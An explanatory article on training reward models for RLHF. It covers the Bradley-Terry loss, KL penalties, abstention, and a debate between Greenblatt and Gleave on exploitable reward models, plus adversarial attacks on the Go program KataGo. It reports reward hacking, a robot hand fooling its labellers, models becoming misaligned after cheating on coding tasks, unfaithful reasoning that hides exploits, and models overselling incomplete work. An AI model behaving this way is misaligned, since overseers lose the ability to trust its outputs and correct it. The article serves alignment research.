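# Training reward models to abstain on inputs that would confuse or deceive people

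## How reward models are trained, and what it means for one to abstain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to score another AI system's outputs, so that a person doesn't have to read every one. Developers use reward models to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

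The reward model's score is only a prediction of what people would think of an output, and a policy in training may find outputs that score well but that people would reject. In a 2023 exchange, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave arrived at one proposed remedy, which is to train the reward model to answer "I don't know" on such outputs and on outputs that people cannot judge. How much this could help depends on how the training loop works and on what counts as an error.

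### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave RLHF its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. They used a reward model because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can practically rate. Instead, people rate a small sample, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the policy trains against the model.

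For language models, the usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Before starting the loop itself, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by about 40 contractors.

First, people compare outputs. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is a quick way to gather them.

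Next, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on their two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for short, in this way:

$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

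where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and fitting it means choosing the parameters that make the observed human choices most probable. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that amounts to minimising the loss

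$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. A pair costs almost nothing when the preferred answer scores far higher, and a great deal when the model has the order confidently wrong.

This formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A middling score therefore does not indicate uncertainty. A predicted preference of 50% is also ambiguous, because people may find the two answers equally good, or the training data may have contained nothing like either of them. A reward model that abstains needs another signal to distinguish these cases.

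Then comes the training of the policy $\pi$. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. They added the penalty to curb overoptimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

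How much protection does that give? The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two outputs that people would rate the same, and let the reward model overrate one of them by a single point. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the overrated output against the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting model would have produced it once in a trillion tries, it stays rare. If the starting model produced it once in ten thousand, it may well become the usual answer. The KL penalty thus guards well against outputs that were almost impossible to begin with, and poorly against mistakes that lie close to home.

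The last step is to collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, fit a new reward model and train again. Christiano and colleagues ran all these processes at the same time, and reported that feedback gathered during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues say this cycle can continue indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models.

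### Where learned reward models remain in use

Much of the training of language models in 2026 does not use a learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, and the result serves as the reward. Developers still use learned reward models where no such check exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes using rules and verifiers for logic, code and science, and RLHF for the rest. *GLM-5* (2026), which reports on another model, describes combining three signals for tasks such as writing, role-play and translation: fixed rules, reward models that output only a score, and "generative" reward models, which are language models that write an assessment. The developers consider the score-only kind the most open to exploitation by the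 policy.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped score-only reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, it trains the policy network to grade answers as well as produce them, using written criteria and only a small set of human annotations. This reduces the human input but doesn't remove it.

Reward models of some kind seem hard to replace for open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training with a verifier to training with a reward model, using several kinds of prompts. With the verifier, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the prompts, and further gains required a reward model. The experiments covered single answers without extended reasoning, so the finding may not extend to long agent tasks.

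### Adversarial inputs and three kinds of failure

An adversarial input is one that a search finds because a model makes an error on it. The textbook attacker is an outsider, such as a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In RLHF, the reward model's input is a prompt together with the policy's output, and the training process does the searching. It samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model scores them wrongly, so it can find adversarial inputs without any intent to deceive. Outsiders can interfere too, for instance a hired labeller who plants bad comparisons, but the usual attacker is the developer's own optimiser, which runs throughout training.

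An output may get a score it does not deserve for three quite different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The reward model may mispredict people's judgments. For example, it may score a bad output highly because it has learned to associate good answers with a surface feature, such as length or a confident tone. Anyone who read the output would see that it was bad, so a single human label would expose the mistake.

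People comparing two responses may disagree with one another, or one person may be unable to decide. Such cases are common. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some of these contractors' comparisons predicted the same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors held out from training with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model that fails to match people's choices more than a quarter of the time may therefore be about as good as the labels allow, and its accuracy alone does not show how many of those mismatches are the model's mistakes.

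In the 2017 system, labellers could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or abstain by marking the pair as impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues recorded equal pairs as a 50/50 preference and left the incomparable ones out of the data. The reward model therefore never learned which pairs people couldn't compare, and it scored similar clips like any others. An abstaining reward model would also learn from the pairs marked as incomparable.

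Finally, people may be deceived and give a clear but wrong verdict. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. A reward model may predict such verdicts perfectly. More labels of the same sort confirm the error, and because the labellers feel no doubt, their labels contain no hesitation for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good.

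Deception differs from random labelling noise because it affects particular outputs, and a policy that earns reward for those outputs will produce more of them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random noise by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. Such errors affect all outputs alike and average out over many labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists exploiting errors in human judgement and manipulating the human teacher among the possible pitfalls of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

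### Abstention, coverage and selective error

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the definitions now in common use. An abstaining model combines a scorer $f$, which gives an answer for every input, with a rule $g$, which is 1 when the model returns that answer and 0 when it returns "don't know" instead.

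For a reward model, let $z$ be a prompt together with an output, let $f(z)$ be the prediction that a person would approve or reject it, and let $h(z)$ be the verdict that a person actually gives. Two numbers then describe the model's performance:

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(g(z)=1\big), \qquad \text{selective error} = P\big(f(z) \neq h(z) \,\big|\, g(z)=1\big).$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective error is the error rate among those answers. Neither number means much without the other, since a model that answers only the easiest input in a thousand can have a selective error of zero.

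The simplest rule measures confidence and abstains when it falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence measure is good, also lowers selective error. A developer can set a tolerable error and seek the highest coverage, or set the coverage and seek the lowest error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate problems. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach with an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of small photographs. When it abstained on about 21% of them, its error on the rest fell below 1%. The same rule can be used for numerical scores, with error measured by how far a score is from the correct one instead of whether a verdict is right or wrong. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv trained the scorer and the abstention rule together, for both verdicts and numerical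 scores.

Now take 100 outputs of a policy, and suppose that a reward model without any rule for abstaining misjudges 14 of them. With a threshold, the figures might look like this:

| Rule | Outputs answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 14 | 100% | 14% |
| Moderate threshold | 80 | 4 | 80% | 5% |
| Strict threshold | 50 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

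At the moderate threshold, the model withholds judgment on 20 outputs, of which it would have judged 10 wrongly and 10 correctly. The training algorithm still needs a numerical reward for those 20, so someone has to decide whether to use a human label, a low fixed score, or a second opinion. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second opinion. Its reward model passes the pairs on which it is uncertain to a stronger and more expensive language model. At equal cost, this did significantly better than sending pairs to the stronger model at random.

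The 5% selective error in the table holds only for the outputs on which it was measured. Suppose three of the four remaining errors are overratings. Training the policy favours outputs like these, which may eventually make up 30 of every 100. If the reward model still answers on 80, its selective error is then at least 30 in 80, or 37.5%, even though the scorer and the rule have not changed. To prevent this, the rule has to make the model abstain on the outputs that the policy moves towards, and good results on the original outputs do not show that it will.

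The error rate in the table does not count errors caused by deception. Suppose the output misled the person in five of the 76 answers in the moderate row that agree with the human verdict. The table would still show an error of 5%, but measured against what people would say if they understood the outputs, the error would be 9 in 80, or 11%. No number of ordinary labels would reveal the difference.

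### Reward models that abstain and chatbots that decline

Much recent research on abstention studies chatbots that say "I don't know" to their users, where the policy abstains rather than the reward model. The usual scheme, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes, gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an abstention a reward of 0, and a wrong answer a penalty of $\lambda$. If the chatbot's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, its expected reward is $q - \lambda(1-q)$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) belongs to this line of work.

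The same arithmetic would work for a reward model, but the situation is different. The chatbot's reward comes from a checker that has the right answer, whereas a reward model is used because no such checker exists, and its only standard is human judgement. A user who gets an abstention from the chatbot can look elsewhere, but a reward model's abstentions go to a training process that is also searching for outputs the model overrates. Either model can also abstain when the other does not. A reward model may score a chatbot's plain "I don't know" with full confidence, since people find a refusal easy to judge, and abstain on a fluent proof that none of them can follow.

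## The view that weak reward models only cost more human labels

In his research agenda for FAR AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave argued that attackers can fool practically every current machine-learning system, and that this undermines any plan in which one model trains or checks another. He put RLHF among the plans most at risk, because training rewards the policy for exploiting the reward model. Greenblatt agreed that reward models have exploitable errors, but objected that in RLHF these errors increase the number of human labels needed for a good policy and have little other effect.

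### How the training loop corrects exploits

Greenblatt's argument depends on the last step of the training loop, in which people compare fresh outputs of the improved policy. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with many headings. Training makes headings more common, so many answers in the next batch of comparisons have too many. People mark these answers down, the developers refit the reward model, and further training removes the headings. The policy may then start producing invented references because they also score well, and the correction process repeats.

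The strongest form of the argument is that the worst errors are also the easiest to find. If an exploit appears in 30% of the policy's outputs, people will see it in about 30 of the next 100 they check. They will probably miss an exploit that affects one output in a million, but it also has little effect on the policy's average quality.

Gleave first took Greenblatt to mean that enough rounds of labels would produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt replied that robustness is unnecessary because the reward model only has to be accurate, on average, about the current policy's outputs. It can be wildly wrong about everything else. Each round of labels allows a little more optimisation, after which the developers need another round.

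Greenblatt gave no formula, but a standard inequality expresses the idea. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the reward model's error on the current policy's outputs, and let $B$ be the largest error it can make on any single output. If training then changes the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the average error on the new outputs satisfies

$$\varepsilon' \;\le\; \varepsilon + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

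A small step with a KL of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of $B$ to the error. If people label new outputs after every such step and the refitted reward model learns from them, the error can stay small throughout training. If the developers keep training with the same reward model, then by a KL of 2 the inequality no longer rules out the largest possible error on every output. A less robust reward model therefore requires smaller steps and more labels.

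Greenblatt expected the cost of human labels to fall. Based on what he described as a limited understanding, he thought that RLHF already needed few enough labels to be commercially popular and that more powerful models needed even fewer. Gleave suggested that this might be because larger models already represent more of the tasks people care about, so RLHF only has to pick out the right one. Greenblatt added that companies have a strong incentive to use fewer labels, and that anyone worried about the cost should work on reducing it directly, since adversarial robustness is probably not the best way to do so. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other forms of scalable oversight.

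Robustness and label cost are also closely related in practice. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to run RLHF and see how long it takes before the policy exploits the model. That fits Greenblatt's account, but it also means that a developer learns how many extra labels a weak reward model requires only after collecting them.

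### The assumptions about people and about harm

The loop works only if people recognise an exploit when they see it. Greenblatt acknowledged at the outset that RLHF needs people whom the AI cannot fool, but he regarded that as a separate problem. When an output fools people, as the robot hand's false grasp did, new labels only reinforce the exploit. Greenblatt worried more about this failure than about mispredicted judgements, and he reserved the term "reward hacking" for it. He described a reward model that mispredicts people's judgements as merely sample-inefficient. Gleave used "reward hacking" for the misprediction, so they disagreed partly about terminology.

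Greenblatt's other assumption is about the period between an exploit's discovery and its correction, when training rewards bad outputs. He expected this to make the policy somewhat less useful. He reasoned that a policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, so the problem should show up early, while it is easy to study and companies want it fixed. He also saw no reason why a policy that had spent some of its training on exploits would generalise differently afterwards.

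He limited this view to what he called low-stakes alignment, where no single output does irreparable damage and average performance is what matters. If one output could cause a disaster, correcting it in the next round would be too late. For such cases, he thought an always-correct reward model would be a valuable filter on the policy's outputs, if anyone could build one.

Later experiments show that the claim of harmlessness does not hold in general, though it may hold under many conditions. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), which Greenblatt co-authored, reported that language models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks could become misaligned far beyond those tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov, mentored by Greenblatt, later trained two other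 models to cheat on coding tasks and found essentially no misalignment beyond the cheating.

### Fresh labels in the 2017 experiments

The best early evidence for the correcting effect of new labels comes from Christiano and colleagues, who compared training with and without new labels. Their main experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The judges, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to judge each pair. They made about 700 comparisons per robotics task and 5,500 per game, which took between half an hour and five hours.

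On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On the Atari games, the system was also trained with synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true score. With these, it matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels typically worked slightly less well than synthetic ones. With human labels, the policy did not get past the first level of Q*bert, and the researchers suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing.

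To decide which pairs to send to people, the researchers trained three reward models on different resamplings of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent the ones for which the three models' predictions differed most. They called the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

They then tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. The policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. The reward model captured only part of the true reward in those situations, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

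This comparison used synthetic labels, which always agreed with the true score. It therefore tested Greenblatt's loop under his assumption that the policy couldn't fool the judge, and fresh labels helped in that case. The policy also started from random behaviour, so there was no competent starting model for a KL penalty to keep it close to.

The labels were also cheap. The researchers reduced the labelling rate during training, halving it each time the number of steps doubled. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and thought that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. However, the tasks were games and simulated robots, where an ordinary person can judge a clip in seconds, whereas a long technical answer may take an hour to check.

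### What the KL penalty adds

Language model developers usually collect labels in large batches and train the policy against a fixed reward model between batches. Greenblatt agreed that without fresh data, this would probably be hopeless unless something strongly restrained the policy. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which he considered an important part of why RLHF works.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured its effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of outputs, they fitted smaller reward models to its labels, and they trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first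 and then fell. They fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

in which $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta_g$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. (This $\beta_g$ has nothing to do with the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_g - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta_g$ lets training go on for longer before it does harm. Larger reward models and more labels both improved the results, which agrees with Greenblatt's view that the problem eases with scale.

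At a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised policies' scores from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve their gold scores. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings. If it is general, the penalty keeps a policy from going far past the peak in gold score but doesn't raise that peak. A developer who sees only the reward model's score needs new human labels to find the peak.

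None of this refutes Greenblatt, because the experiment never refreshed the reward model, which is the step he relied on. It does show what happens if the refresh comes too late. *Lecture 9* of the textbook RLHF Book presents the same rise and fall as the normal course of over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also warns that when a study uses a second reward model to check a policy, the two reward models can share errors if they were built on the same pretraining data, and the check then understates the damage.

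*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that under some conditions the penalty gives no protection. Whether it protects depends on how common extreme scores are. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of a score above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model, except that one in every thousand of its answers scores in the top trillionth of what the starting model produces. Those answers score about 28 or more if the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$ (a light tail), and at least a million if it is $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail). The policy's KL from the starting model is about 0.02 in both cases, but its average score rises by about 0.03 points with the light tail and by at least 1,000 points with the heavy one. If the tail is heavy, a policy can choose still rarer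 outputs and raise its average score without limit while its KL shrinks towards zero.

If those enormous scores are errors, the policy gets a very high reward but is no better than the model it started as. This failure is also an exception to the strongest form of Greenblatt's argument, because nearly all of the policy's apparent gain comes from an exploit that people would find in only about one in a thousand randomly chosen outputs. Capping the scores would prevent the failure by limiting the largest possible error. Sending the highest-scoring outputs to people first might also prevent it.

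Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested several open models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty leads to better policies. But independence is a strong assumption when training selects for those errors. Their warning was mainly about future sources of reward, which may have heavier tails.

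A different drawback of KL penalties appeared in 2026. Yudelson and Ivanov report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the Anthropic experiments on open models and found that the penalties made the models' written reasoning unfaithful, meaning it no longer reflected what the models were doing. This is plausibly because the penalty favours text resembling the starting model's, even after the behaviour behind it has changed. Unfaithful reasoning would make exploits harder to catch for an overseer who relies on reading it.

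### Training without a separate reward model

In reply, Greenblatt also pointed to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had just published. DPO fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. He thought this should eliminate the robustness problem of ordinary RLHF, because there would be no reward model to attack.

DPO takes the exact solution of the RLHF objective and solves it for the reward:

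$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the term $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy. The developers can then adjust the policy until it assigns the right relative probabilities to the answers that people preferred and rejected.

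There is still a reward model, since the formula turns any policy into one. As before, its scores can be wrong because the comparisons cover a small share of the possible answers and the loss does little to constrain the rest. Suppose that the preferred and the rejected answer to a prompt each start with a probability of 10%. Training might lower the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The ratio between them has gone from 1 to 10, so the loss has improved, but 14.5% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be bad.

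In its basic form, DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy generates no new outputs for people to review. This removes the search for high-scoring outputs, along with the stage at which people would notice that something had gone wrong. Developers can restore that stage by sampling from the trained policy, collecting new comparisons and running DPO again, but they then pay for labels in each round, as before.

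Gleave suspected that DPO had made the exploitation implicit without eliminating it, and he suggested testing this using Gao and colleagues' approach. Rafailov and several co-authors did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). With DPO and related methods, quality declined as the policy moved further from its starting point, much as it does in ordinary RLHF. The decline often began before training had gone through the data once.

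### Whether the cost has fallen since 2023

In arguing with Gleave, Greenblatt said that if labels really were too expensive, RLHF with good human feedback would lose out to training on cheaper and less safe signals, such as automatic checks of outcomes. Such a shift would count against his view, and much of the training of language models has since moved to automatic checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that can verify a proof or run a test is worth using even when human labels are cheap. But developers such as DeepSeek have also cut back on human labels for tasks that no program can check, which is stronger evidence that labels are too expensive.

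Practitioners have also found that they cannot train against a reward model for long. Willison (2024) quotes a comment in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that RLHF has to stop early because the policy quickly learns to game the reward model. Greenblatt would presumably answer that developers can collect more labels and continue training. Karpathy doesn't say in that comment how much this would cost.

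A case from 2026 shows the loop working slowly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The policy learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of its outputs to train later models, which began mentioning them too. The exploit was harmless and easy to see, as Greenblatt would have predicted, but it still spread between models because nobody corrected the outputs before they went into new training data.

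His confidence in commercial incentives looks less secure for exploits that are hard to see. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay published by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, describes models that oversell incomplete work and play down its faults. It attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The essay gives a 70% chance that this behaviour will be much rarer within a year on tasks like those its author was using, and predicts that companies will fix the versions that are easy to notice and measure. It expresses doubt that commercial incentives alone will fix the others, and describes similar behaviour as very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the answer.

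## The view that the cost may be exponential and the damage lasting

Gleave moved partway towards Greenblatt's view after they discussed it. He agreed that in ordinary RLHF, where people keep labelling the current policy's outputs, the problem with an exploitable reward model is that training needs more samples. At worst, training would never converge, and the policy would go from one exploit to the next. Such a policy would be useless but probably not dangerous, and Gleave expected the process to usually work with enough human data and some tuning.

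He still suspected that the number of labels needed could be enormous. It might grow exponentially, whereas it would grow linearly with an overseer that learned the right lesson from each correction. If it did grow exponentially, he said, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's outputs directly. He also found it hard to discuss sample efficiency without numbers, and remarked that even decision trees are, in a sense, a viable but very inefficient route to general AI.

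Greenblatt had cited RLHF's commercial success as evidence that the cost was already low. Gleave replied that GPT-4 and Claude were better than models that imitate internet text, which is a low bar, and that practically unlimited high-quality labels would have made them much better aligned. RLHF is also hard to get working, so the tasks where it visibly works may be the easy ones. Where it works badly, companies will still want a product and may train one on a less reliable signal.

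Labels may also arrive too late. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a policy may exploit its overseer faster than people can correct the overseer. In the exchange with Greenblatt, Gleave expected this to get worse because RLHF had mostly brought out abilities that the starting model already had. Teaching a model to do a task much better than any human in its training data, he argued, would take far more reinforcement learning, and so far more labels. Developers already found it a nuisance to collect labels during training. Greenblatt argued that a model probably has to be smarter than expert humans to predict what they write, so bringing out its existing abilities might be enough for superhuman performance. This part of the dispute now mainly concerns tasks that no program can check, since the others need no human labels.

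On some of those tasks, the output is also too complex for anyone to assess. Greenblatt's loop needs someone to mark the exploit down, so it cannot correct the exploit in these cases, however many labels the developers can afford. Scalable oversight is supposed to help, but Gleave points out in the agenda that it offers no protection against outputs that fool both the person and the AI system assisting them. This led Gleave to suggest that the overseer might say "I don't know".

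### An example with twenty features

To see the difference between exponential and linear cost, suppose that a policy's answers differ in twenty features, each present or absent, such as headings, references, an apology or a confident tone. These features can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways. Suppose also that people can always recognise a bad answer.

In the worst case, each correction fixes only one combination of features. People mark down an answer with headings, a confident tone and no apology, and the reward model still overrates the same answer with an apology added. With twenty features that can each be present or absent, it needs 1,048,576 corrections, which would take almost nine years of full-time work at a minute per label. In the best case, a correction about headings carries over to every answer with headings, so twenty corrections are enough and take twenty minutes.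 With thirty features, the best case needs thirty corrections and the worst case more than a billion.

Real reward models presumably fall somewhere in between. Some mistakes might depend on a pair of features. For example, references might earn too high a score only when the tone is confident. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible settings, so at most 760 corrections would fix all mistakes of that kind. The number of corrections needed grows exponentially only if the mistakes depend on many features at once and the reward model cannot learn the pattern from examples.

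Greenblatt's answer, applied to this example, is that nobody has to fix a million combinations, because the policy's answers fall into very few of them. If nearly all of its current answers fall into 50 combinations, 50 corrections make the reward model accurate about the current policy, even in the worst case. If training moves the policy to 50 new combinations in each of 40 rounds, the total is 2,000 corrections.

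But 40 rounds may not be enough, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring combinations, which include the reward model's worst mistakes. If the reward model overrates even one combination in ten, there would be about 105,000 exploits. Correcting 50 per round could take more than 2,000 rounds, with the policy moving from one exploit to the next, as Gleave described. The KL penalty would keep the policy from reaching many of these exploits, and an exploit that scores below a good answer does no harm. Only experiments can show how much these two facts help.

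Researchers could decide between Gleave's and Greenblatt's views by measuring how the total number of labels needed to reach a fixed quality of policy grows as the task acquires more independent ways to go wrong. Gao and colleagues' method, which uses a large reward model in place of people, would make this affordable, provided that the researchers updated the smaller reward model after every round. Gleave would be right if each additional way to go wrong roughly doubled the labels needed, and Greenblatt would be right if each added about the same number. The researchers could also train a policy directly on the large model's scores to see whether the smaller reward model was saving any labels.

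### Rolling the policy back

Gleave also proposed a training method that would never leave the policy with a reward for exploiting its overseer. The developers save a copy of the policy, then train the original against the current reward model. People label the trained policy's outputs, and the developers refit the reward model to those labels. They then discard the trained policy and train the saved copy against the corrected reward model.

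If the reward model overrates headings, for example, the first attempt produces a policy that uses too many. People mark its answers down, and the second attempt starts from a policy that has never earned a reward for excessive headings. The developers can do this once for each saved copy, or repeat it until people approve of the result and then move on.

Gleave expected the rollback method to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF. He called the difference the "robustness tax" and thought it would be a useful measure of how much weak reward models really cost. If ordinary RLHF reached a certain quality with 50,000 labels and the rollback method needed 200,000, keeping exploits out of the policy's training history would take four times as many labels. His agenda also uses the term for the accuracy that a model loses when developers make it robust. In 2022, the image classifier with the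 best guaranteed resistance to small changes in an image got 84% of ordinary images right, which non-robust classifiers had achieved four years earlier.

In a similar scheme from the agenda, developers periodically reset the policy to an earlier copy and continue training with the current overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same attack repeatedly, whereas in ordinary training it has to withstand an attack the first time it meets one. Developers can also compare the policy trained with the old overseer to the one trained with the new, and treat a large difference as a sign that one of the policies exploited its overseer.

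Both schemes depend on people recognising exploits, so neither helps with outputs that nobody can judge. Greenblatt asked which safety property the rollback was supposed to improve. The only one that seemed important to him was the number of samples needed, which the rollback increases. The rollback is worth the extra samples only if a period of training on exploits changes the policy in ways that later corrections do not undo.

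### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Gleave's doubts about how much correction could do also came from experience with adversarial training, in which developers deliberately attack a model and retrain it on the inputs that fooled it. RLHF with fresh labels does something similar implicitly. Deliberate adversarial training had made models harder to fool but still vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the implicit version should work better.

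Much of his evidence came from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. They trained a second program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could look up the moves KataGo favoured in any position, but had no access to KataGo's internal parameters.

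The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring rules for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without searching future moves, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack.

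The new attacker exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo rated such rings as almost impossible to capture and did not defend them until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly less successful attack that won 94% of games and took 8% of that computing power.

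The attacker played Go so poorly that it lost to human amateurs. Its strategy was simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the research team, learned it and repeatedly beat KataGo without a computer's help. Without further training, the attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The best human players would struggle to beat either program once in a hundred games.

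In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including Gleave, tested three defences for KataGo and beat them all. KataGo's developers had not designed it to withstand attacks, so it had been reasonable to hope that some effort would fix the problem.

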